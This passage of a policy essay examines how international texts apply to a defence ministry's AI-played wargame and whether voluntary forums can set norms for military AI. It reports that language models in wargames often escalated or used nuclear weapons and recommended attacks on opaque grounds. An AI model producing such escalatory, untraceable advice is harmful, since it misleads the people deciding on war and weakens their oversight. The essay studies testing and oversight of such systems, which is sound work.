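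One quite demanding principle among these is that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. For the ministry, tracing would mean following the memo's recommendation back to the 155 winning games, and from there to the moves that decided them. Staff might find that the model playing the neighbour nearly always gave way after losing the bridges, even when the umpire reported public fury. Explaining why it gave way would be harder, even with the model's written reasons.

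The Blueprint's demand for human control over nuclear weapons clearly extends to advice, because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision to use them. If the ministry belonged to a nuclear-armed state and one of its options included a nuclear strike, the wargame could be such an action. A person would then have to be involved in both producing the advice and acting on it. The Blueprint says nothing as explicit about conventional attacks.

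Pathways to Action gives the ministry the most to do. Under paragraph 12 of this REAIM document, decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and this isn't limited to combat. In this case the software ranked the options and staff copied the ranking into a memo. Whether that replaced anyone's judgement depends partly on what the minister does next. Using the memo could satisfy the paragraph if the minister has an afternoon to question it, but five minutes could be too short.

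Other paragraphs are easier to apply. Under them, the ministry should use the software only for purposes for which it has tested it, so a game validated for teaching junior officers could not supply options to the cabinet without new tests. It should keep audit trails. Training should cover the chain of command as well as the operators, and in many countries that chain includes the defence minister. States and individuals should answer for omissions as well as actions, which would include the officer who left the 20 general wars off the page. The paragraph on legal reviews adds little, because it concerns weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a wargame hardly counts as any of these.

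How much this matters depends first on whether the government has endorsed the text. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Finland, Pakistan and Ukraine as endorsers, but not India or Israel.

### The Political Declaration

The US-led declaration also covers more than weapons. The first version, the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), concerns "military AI capabilities", which "may include" AI in autonomous systems. It calls for the military use of AI to be accountable, "including" during military operations. On that wording, a wargame in a ministry office is not exempt merely because no operation has begun.

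The revised version, on which Steene and Jenks comment, requires senior officials to oversee "high-consequence applications". Advice on whether to attack a neighbour is among the most consequential applications, so a senior official would have to oversee the game's development as well as its use. The ministry would also have to define what the game is for, test it for that purpose and give its own auditors the documentation.

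Training is the weak point, because the measure may not cover the minister. The summary in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, calls it "staff training", but the declaration itself refers to people who use a system or approve its use. Here, the planning director approved the game and the staff ran it, while the minister only read a page about it. Yet the training is meant to counter automation bias, which does the most damage when it affects the person making the decision.

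### The General Assembly's resolutions

The scope of resolution 80/58 depends on the phrase "in the military domain" in its title. A defence ministry's game about a border war presumably falls within that domain. This would be less certain if a foreign ministry, or an interior ministry that runs the border police, had commissioned the same game, because states define the military domain differently. Whether the resolution covers a game could therefore depend more on which ministry commissioned it than on its subject.

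Even if the resolution applies, it requires little of the ministry. The General Assembly has affirmed that international law applies to military AI in matters it already governs, and no specific rule governs how a state should play a wargame. But the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Seizing the bridges before the neighbour's troops arrive, as the staff recommended, would therefore probably be illegal, regardless of how often it won in the wargame.

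The Blueprint names the Charter among the laws that apply to military AI, but complying with it does not affect the game's score. A legal adviser who read only the memo could not tell whether the neighbour had attacked first in any of the winning games.

Officials who wanted more guidance could turn to the proposals for norms in the secretary-general's 2025 report. The report summarises what states submitted, without prejudice to their individual positions, so none of these proposals is a common standard. On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved a draft resolution to follow resolution 80/58. According to Nguyen's article on the South Korean government's website, the draft provides for a "structured dialogue". This provision would not change anything in the planning office, but the country's diplomats could use the dialogue to ask how other governments handle such games.

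### The description of autonomous weapons

The CCW talks may eventually produce binding rules, but the ministry's game is outside their scope. The expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A model in the game can select a bridge, but it has no weapon to engage it with. The wording the group agreed in September 2026 also depends on these three functions.

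The answer could change if the ministry later connected the same models to armed drones for a live exercise. The description could cover the combined system if it could identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. According to the chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript, a system's intended purpose is irrelevant, so it would not matter that the ministry had built the software for games and only intended to practise.

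Some of the requirements for weapons would also make sense for wargames. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep draft provisions on testing weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also said the weapons' functioning should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair presented the final report in the session transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said the report's measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

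The equivalent for the ministry would be knowing how its recommendation changes if the neighbour has an ally, the deadline moves or staff describe the valley differently. The ICRC did not ask for anything like this when it listed what the draft lacked. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, whether soldiers or civilians, and limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Both proposals cover only weapons, so they would not affect a minister's briefing.

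### Does a game need rules?

It is reasonable to object that a wargame harms no one, and that planners need the freedom to examine bad options, even illegal ones, if only to understand what a rival might try. If staff had to justify every simulated attack, they would probably explore fewer options and learn less.

The objection is right about playing the game but less convincing about using the result. The memo can lead to a real attack, just as an outdated intelligence record can. A simulation may also alarm outsiders. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared a real attack. A game on a ministry's computers is less visible than a military exercise, but if the neighbour learned that the ministry had simulated seizing the bridges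 250 times, the neighbour might hurry to occupy them.

Norms are therefore best applied when staff use a wargame's result to support advice on mobilisation, deterrence or the use of force. Staff would have to meet certain standards at that point, but they could play whatever they liked for training and research.

AI advice is hard to separate from ordinary staff work. Officers already rely on spreadsheets and search engines, and defence ministries have used computer models of combat for decades. An officer might ask a chatbot how a neighbouring country would react, then write a memo with the answer in mind, and no register of AI systems would capture that.

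Military planning procedures do make some useful distinctions, though. American joint doctrine divides planning into seven steps. Staff wargame the possible courses of action in the fourth, compare them in the fifth and ask the commander to approve one in the sixth. The staff in the invented case went straight from the game to the recommendation. In a proper comparison, they would have weighed the 62 per cent chance of winning the game against the 8 per cent of games that ended in general war, and also considered the cost and the law.

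A norm could apply to the document this process produces without covering every question an officer types into a chatbot. It would miss informal conversations, but it would cover the paper a cabinet relies on when deciding whether to fight. Staff officers are used to stating in such papers where their intelligence comes from and how confident they are in it.

The comparison with older combat models is a stronger point, because those models can also mislead a minister, and most of the norms below would improve their use too. But an analyst using a conventional attrition model can usually find the assumptions behind a predicted loss of tanks and change them one at a time. Nobody can yet do this with the assumptions that lead a language model to simulate a cabinet backing down.

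### Norms for the ministry

Researchers have proposed parts of a standard for AI wargames, and professional wargamers have older principles that would also apply. The REAIM process had access to some of this expertise through Kenneth Payne, who ran the games in which models often used nuclear weapons and was one of the commissioners behind GC REAIM's report.

The first requirement would be to test the models for escalation before anyone relies on them. Rivera and colleagues urged great caution in using language models for strategic military or diplomatic decisions, and Drinkall offers a benchmark to standardise tests before deployment. For example, the ministry could run its own crisis scenario with and without a deadline and count how often the models attack when a settlement is available. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states supplement voluntary norms with robust testing protocols.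 A shared protocol would make it harder for each ministry to choose a test that its software would pass.

The ministry should also compare the models with people, as Lamparth and colleagues did. It could not organise 1,000 games for officers and diplomats, but it could run 12 in which the home side seizes the bridges. If that option worked as well against people as against models, the home side would win about seven games, and would win three or fewer in only about one in 100 such series. Twelve games are therefore enough to detect a large difference, but not a small one. The human players would not necessarily be right, but the minister should know if their results differed from the models' results.

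Professional wargaming ethics are largely about protecting a game from people who want a particular answer. Stephen Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, warned in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (2014) that bosses, players and sponsors can all distort a game. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack. The controllers restored the ships and limited what he could do next. He stepped aside in protest, and his criticism became public.

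No player in the ministry's game could resign if the umpire model reversed a defeat or staff deleted the games in which the neighbour behaved awkwardly, so the problem would have to be visible in the records. Staff should define a win before the first game, and keep the model versions, the instructions and every run, including those they discard. Otherwise they could try several scoring rules and report only the one that favours the bridges. An officer from outside the planning team could read a random sample of the games and attach a dissent to the memo.

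The memo should also disclose which moves and rulings came from a machine. The British defence ministry's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts the players' decisions at the centre of a wargame and cautions that wargames do not predict what will happen. Many professionals use "wargame" only for games with human players, and would call the 1,000 runs a simulation. The label matters because a minister who hears that an option won a wargame may assume that experienced officers debated the moves.

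A wargame played by AI models should not be the sole basis for a decision. Lamparth and colleagues advise policymakers to be cautious about following strategies that AI recommends, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* treats such games as a supplement to other research. A rule that only forbids sole reliance would be too easy to satisfy, because a minister almost always has other documents to cite.

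A stricter rule would require independent evidence for the assumption the option depends on, which here is that the neighbour will back down once it has lost the bridges. The ministry could ask its ambassador to the neighbour, or look at what the neighbour did in earlier crises. A second language model would not count as independent, because it could make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose the staff did all this, the bridges option succeeded in only three of the 12 games against people, and the ambassador expected the neighbour to fight. The new memo would give those findings next to the 62 per cent and include the legal adviser's opinion. It would also state that models had played both governments and the umpire, and that general war had followed in 8 per cent of the games that began at the bridges but in less than 1 per cent of those that began with talks. The minister could still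 recommend the bridges to the cabinet, but would have to explain why.

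## Can forums without binding power set norms for strategic AI?

In the invented border crisis, the ministry did much more than any international text requires. It could recommend its procedure at the next REAIM summit, but the summit could not make other governments adopt it. Voluntary agreements have nonetheless changed how states behave, mostly when outsiders could see a breach or when following the rule also served a state's own interests. Outsiders see very little of an AI wargame, so a norm for such games would depend mainly on states' self-interest.

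### How norms spread

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, people with strong views about proper conduct try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, did so after the battle of Solferino in 1859, and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. If enough governments agree, the norm spreads quickly, because leaders want to appear legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. Eventually states follow it out of habit, and professional training passes the habit on. Governments no longer debate whether medical staff deserve protection in war, even though some armies still attack them.

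Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the fast stage rarely begins before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Some "critical" states, meaning those without which the norm could not achieve its purpose, must also have accepted it. The campaign for women's right to vote fits this pattern. It took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade 20 countries, about a third of the states that then existed. Some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink offer no theory of why the threshold should be a third, so it is only a rough guide.

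A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64, and the early REAIM summits came close to that number. The text from The Hague had more than 50 endorsements by RSIS's count and more than 60 by the host's, including those of China and the United States. The Seoul text had 61. If those endorsements had brought the norm near its tipping point, support should have grown quickly afterwards. Instead it fell to 45 states, or 23 per cent, for the text from A Coruña, which neither China nor the United States endorsed.

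This doesn't refute the theory, because the A Coruña text was much more demanding of governments than the first one. 45 states is a reasonable start for a new and more demanding norm.

UN votes are a poor measure of progress towards a third. The draft resolution of October 2026 had the support of 171 states, 89 per cent of the membership, but they voted to hold a dialogue. The 2025 resolution similarly convened meetings for states to "further share perspectives", according to UNODA. A government can vote for talks because it wants a standard, wants to argue against one, or is curious about what others will say. China voted for the 2025 resolution and declined to endorse the A Coruña text two months later. No state has accepted a norm on AI wargames, because no forum has proposed one.

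The debate on autonomous weapons shows why the support of critical states matters, as well as the number of states in favour. Around 100 countries wanted to regulate weapons with little or no human oversight, according to Africanews, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed this. A norm that more than half of all states support but several leading producers reject would leave many of these weapons unaffected. For wargames, the critical states are those whose armed forces are building AI into their planning. The United States, with its Thunderforge programme, is the clearest case.

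Campaigners for a wargame norm would also struggle to interest the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, people were least willing to accept lethal force without human control. Those who objected to it on principle were not generally more opposed to the other uses. The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general is beneficial.

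People who worried about the risks of AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see military AI as strategically necessary. If so, warnings about dangerous wargame software might persuade some voters that their own country needs better software sooner. But the survey took place in January 2026, a month before the war on Iran, and the school strike in Minab may since have changed some opinions about software that advises commanders.

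### Four precedents

The ban on anti-personnel mines fits the theory best. About 60 states supported it by May 1997. France and the United Kingdom, which both produced mines, joined them in the middle of that year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made mines have stopped.

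Breaches of the mine ban are fairly easy to detect because mines stay in the ground, injure people and can often be identified by type. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently scattered banned mines around the city of Izium. Ukraine is a party to the treaty, and its government said it would study the findings.

Unlike a summit declaration, the mine ban is legally binding on its members. But the governments and campaigners who started it had no power over anyone else, and they acted after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. The norm has since weakened. The United States, which never joined the treaty, agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Of those five, only Finland is on the list of states that endorsed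 the A Coruña text. Fear of Russia may have made the other four reluctant to accept new limits on their armed forces, though Finland endorsed the text despite its long border with Russia.

The UN's norms for cyberspace had the widest support of the four precedents and perhaps the least effect on conduct. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One norm is that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine.

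It was hard to prove who had caused the blackout. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020. Most of the progress since 2015 has been in diplomacy. Governments cite the norms when they accuse each other of attacks, and in 2025 they set up a permanent UN mechanism. According to PressAfrik, its work includes threat prevention, international law and help for less capable states. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* records that all states welcomed the progress in these talks, even as cyberspace was becoming more of a conflict zone. The norms may have prevented some attacks, but nobody can count the operations that governments decided against.

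The Montreux Document of 2008 restates the existing law that applies to private military and security companies and adds more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it. Switzerland and the Red Cross began work on it before guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Baghdad in 2007, which made the subject more urgent. About 60 states now support it, roughly as many as endorsed the Seoul Blueprint. China and the United States were among its first 17 supporters.

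This document has changed some national rules even though it is not binding. Since 2015, Switzerland has required companies based there that provide security services abroad to join an international code of conduct that grew out of it. The US Department of Defense requires its private security contractors to meet a professional standard based on the document and the code. Survivors and journalists often expose killings by contractors, but outsiders rarely find out when an official skips a background check. The rules work mainly because a government can refuse to license or pay a company that does not comply. They do little to restrain governments that prefer less scrupulous contractors. Russia never supported the document, and UN investigators found that Malian troops and foreign fighters executed at least 500 people in Moura in March 2022. The foreign fighters were widely identified as members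 of Russia's Wagner Group.

The most recent precedent concerns missiles that destroy satellites. Russia tested one in November 2021 and created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct such tests and invited other states to do the same. That December, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for the pledge, while China and Russia voted against it. By the end of 2023 fewer than 40 states had made the pledge, which is another reason not to treat votes as acceptance.

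No state carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge, and a breach would have been obvious because radars track the debris. But these tests were already rare, with China, the United States, India and Russia destroying one satellite each between 2007 and 2021, or four in about 15 years. If tests occur at random at that rate, there is a 45 per cent chance of a three-year gap even without a pledge. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite.

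These norms seem more likely to change conduct when others can identify who broke a rule, or when someone, such as a government hiring guards, can insist on compliance. The number of supporters doesn't explain which ones did. Every UN member accepted the cyber norms, while the Montreux Document has had a traceable effect on national rules with about 60 supporters.

### The temptation to cheat

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI. A simple model shows when they could escape it. Suppose two rival states agree not to let an AI system advise on an attack until it has passed a long series of tests for escalation. If both keep the rule, each gets a payoff of 3 a year. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 because it can plan faster, and its rival gets 0. If both break it, neither gains a lead, both rely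 on untested advice, and each gets 1.

If the two states chose only once, each would do better by breaking the rule, whatever the other did. Both would then get 1, when they could have had 3 if both kept it. But rivals deal with each other year after year, so a state that cheats today may be worse off later. Suppose the other side detects a breach with probability q each year, and both then abandon the rule for good. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is caught and loses 2 a year from then on.

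Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the state cares about the future. Let δ be the value it places today on a payoff due next year, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Call the payoffs T for breaking the rule alone, R when both keep it and P when both break it. Keeping the rule pays if

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + 2q).

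| Chance of detecting a breach each year (q) | Lowest weight on next year at which restraint pays (δ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |

If every breach comes to light, even a fairly short-sighted government will keep the rule. If only one in 20 comes to light each year, the government must value next year at no less than 91 per cent of this year. That threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because this weight, δ, also depends on whether the arrangement will last. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a war or a new technology will make the rule irrelevant, δ cannot exceed 0.90 even for a perfectly patient government. That government would therefore keep a rule against destroying satellites but break the one on wargames.

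For wargames, 0.05 may be too high. In their survey of norms for military AI, *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) point out that a system with AI can look the same as one without it, can switch between the two modes and can receive a software update after an inspection. It may also be hard to tell at what point AI influenced a decision. These difficulties apply even to weapons and targeting software. In Minab there were a crater, victims and satellite images, yet outsiders still depend on anonymous officials to learn what the software did. A cabinet paper based on an untested wargame leaves no physical trace, and if the cabinet rejects the advice, no event abroad prompts anyone to look for the paper. A rival would probably hear of it only through a spy or a leak.

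Secrecy also makes false accusations more likely, and these can destroy an agreement that both sides are keeping. Suppose again that a rival detects a real breach 5 per cent of the time, but also makes a false accusation in 2 per cent of the years when the other side keeps the rule. The weight a state must put on the future for restraint to be worthwhile then rises from 0.91 to 0.96. If false accusations occur in more than about one year in 30, restraint is not worthwhile at any weight, because the agreement is likely to collapse before even a patient state can benefit from it.

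The payoffs are only illustrative, and real governments rarely react so drastically. When the United States supplied mines to Ukraine, most members of the mine ban did not go back to using them. A milder response keeps one mistake from ending an agreement, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating.

Inspections could make detection more likely. Sweijs and Romansky cite a project in which Norway and the United Kingdom worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock-up nuclear weapon, as evidence that secrecy can sometimes be overcome. A defence ministry could similarly deposit sealed, dated records of its tests with a trusted body, which would open them if a dispute arose. If this raised q from 0.05 to 0.2, the required weight would fall to 0.71. But the records would cover only the games the ministry declared, and it could run others on any computer, where they would be harder for inspectors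 to find than warheads in a bunker.

### Rules that need no policing

The model assumes that a state gains by breaking the rule. This is doubtful for many of the norms proposed for wargames. A ministry that skips the tests saves time, but it may then follow bad advice into a war. If this risk reduces the payoff for being the only one to break the rule from 4 to 2, and keeping the rule is worth 3, the ministry has no reason to cheat, even if nobody could find out.

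Brekelmans made a similar point in the same comments to Reuters, saying that how quickly China and Russia were moving made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand". On this view, a government should want to know that its model becomes aggressive near a deadline, just as it would want to know whether its tanks start in cold weather.

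Forums could then help without restraining anyone, because governments that want to test their software often do not know how. According to *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the research institute SIPRI, the inner workings of AI systems are often opaque, armed forces lack skilled staff, and existing tests are expensive and far from comprehensive. Each state is working on these problems alone, without shared terms or lessons.

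Goussac and Boulanin recommend acting when an armed force buys a system, because designers have made many of the important choices by then, and these may be difficult to change later. Buyers should question whether they need AI, stay able to test suppliers' claims independently and settle who is responsible for each decision. They should also publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, testing protocols and documentation. For a wargame, the contract could require the supplier to report how often the system's recommendation changes when staff reword the briefing. If ten countries asked for the same figure, suppliers could run one standard test, and a small ministry could compare products without designing its own test.

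However, their study covers AI used to plan military operations and excludes AI used to develop policy. A game that helps a general choose a route would clearly fall within its scope, but one that helps a cabinet decide whether to fight could count as either planning or policy development. Officials who adopt the study's recommendations would therefore have to say that those recommendations apply to advice for ministers.

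Some of this exchange is already happening, often alongside formal negotiations. In March 2026, SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented the study's findings at a side event during the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. That September, according to SIPRI (2026), officials from defence and foreign ministries met companies, NATO, the Red Cross and UNIDIR in Stockholm to compare how they consider the law when designing and buying military AI. UNIDIR also planned to consult software developers, subcontractors and investors on its voluntary guidelines for industry, according to ETV Bharat.

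Self-interest has limits, though, because a ministry bears only part of the harm from a war and its neighbour bears much of the rest. The ministry might carefully test whether a model predicts the neighbour's moves and then use that model to plan a surprise attack. Testing, record-keeping and comparison with human players help the state that does them. But a promise to delay using a system that gives an advantage, or not to simulate a first strike in the middle of a crisis, mainly reassures the other side, so the state is still tempted to break it.

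The interests of officials can also differ from those of their state. The United States had good reason to want accurate records of the buildings it was about to bomb, yet some staff reportedly ignored warnings to check them. A planning officer with a deadline may skip a test that would benefit the country. Superiors and auditors at home are best placed to prevent this because they have access to records that a foreign rival lacks.

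Governments will also keep their most useful results to themselves. If tests showed that a country's model usually recommends concessions after a cyberattack, publishing that result could invite an attack. States can more safely share the test method, such as a set of fictional crises and a scoring scheme, and keep their own scores secret.

### What armed forces have changed

There is little evidence so far that the forums have changed national policy, and the order of events often suggests that national policy influenced them instead. The French defence ministry set out principles for military AI in 2019, the Pentagon in 2020 and the British defence ministry in 2022, all before the first REAIM summit. NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021. Later international texts share much of the content of these earlier documents, and nearly all the national and international documents that Goussac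 and Boulanin compare include reliability and traceability. This agreement, which the summits did not start, could be the beginning of a norm.

Of the three countries whose purchasing Goussac and Boulanin studied, the United Kingdom has gone furthest in turning principles into institutions. A directive of November 2024 requires safe and responsible practices in every defence project that includes AI. Each military command has since named a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the ministry began a pilot that tests models against its own benchmarks for reliability and security. Goussac and Boulanin link these steps to Britain's 2022 AI strategy and 2025 defence review, not to a summit. The defence review also promised a targeting network by 2027 that would cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

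The British officers were in place before the A Coruña summit recommended that each government consider naming one. The summit's text could now help spread the practice to countries that have no such post. That would be a real achievement, but it would depend on another endorser creating the post and saying why.

The other two countries, the United States and Ukraine, are less encouraging. In August 2023, six months after the summit in The Hague, the Pentagon announced that it would field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years, much less time than military purchases usually take. It said that its existing ethical policies would apply, but according to Goussac and Boulanin, it remains unclear how they could work at that speed. Ukrainian units can order from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, which reportedly pass a legal and ethical review, but few details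 of the review are public. Ukraine has endorsed the A Coruña text, but its digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, because the country needs to innovate quickly.

Sweijs and Romansky call it "norm signalling" when a state professes a norm for its reputation without changing what it does. That may be too harsh for Ukraine, which has some form of review and is fighting for its survival. But outsiders cannot tell from the endorsement alone whether the review became any stricter.

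Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it "remains difficult to establish" how these states carry out their commitments when they buy AI quickly. The defence ministries of Canada and the Netherlands paid for the study. Since the Dutch government began the REAIM summits, the study might have been expected to find more success if there were any. But much of the relevant paperwork is not public, and a ministry could have rewritten a contract after a summit without telling anyone. There is even less evidence on training. The working groups planned under the American declaration could have compared training courses, but that process stopped in 2025.

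The clearest effects so far are on what governments discuss and pay for. The General Assembly's request for a report led 31 states to put their positions in writing, and all five recognised nuclear powers help fund UNIDIR's new centre. This may make later agreements easier, but it isn't evidence that any commander or minister now uses AI differently.

### Sceptics and defenders

Sceptics can accept that norms sometimes work and still doubt that more summits would help. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson questions what agreements can achieve in practice when the most powerful states openly sideline them. Armed forces at war value speed, while diplomacy is slow, and neither China nor the United States seems willing to give up an advantage for the sake of caution. Pearson worries less about a shortage of norms than about a declining will to uphold them. If Pearson is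 right, a fourth or fifth summit text would not help, because the states that most need restraint would ignore it and those that signed would mostly have behaved well anyway.

Voluntary texts could even do harm, because a minister asked by parliament about safeguards could point to an endorsement instead of describing any. Sweijs and Romansky report another objection, that existing humanitarian and human rights law is sufficient and that work on new norms distracts from applying it. This objection is stronger for targeting, where the law is detailed, than for wargames, where no treaty specifies how a ministry should test its software.

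Defenders can reply that governments do not treat these texts as meaningless. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution on the grounds that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global governance regime, as Klare reports. A government that expected the resolution to have no effect would have had less reason to oppose it. This is only modest evidence, since the Trump administration has also opposed UN work on civilian AI, so its vote may reflect its view of the UN more than fear of this resolution.

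Defenders of these forums have a better argument from history. The mine ban spread without China, Russia or the United States, and the rules on private security companies spread partly through contracts. RSIS argues that middle powers can sustain the REAIM process without either superpower. Norms also take time. The campaign for women's votes took eight decades to reach its tipping point, while the first REAIM summit was less than four years ago. In the meantime, international texts can help people inside a government. An officer who wants a month to test a wargame model has a stronger case if the minister has already endorsed an international text that calls for testing.

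The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. The sceptics are probably right that a forum cannot persuade rivals to give up an advantage they can exploit in secret. The defenders have good reason to think a forum can help ministries do what already serves their interests, but most of their evidence comes from other fields. One documented case would be stronger evidence than another 20 endorsements, for example if a ministry rejected a wargame model because it failed a test shared at a summit.
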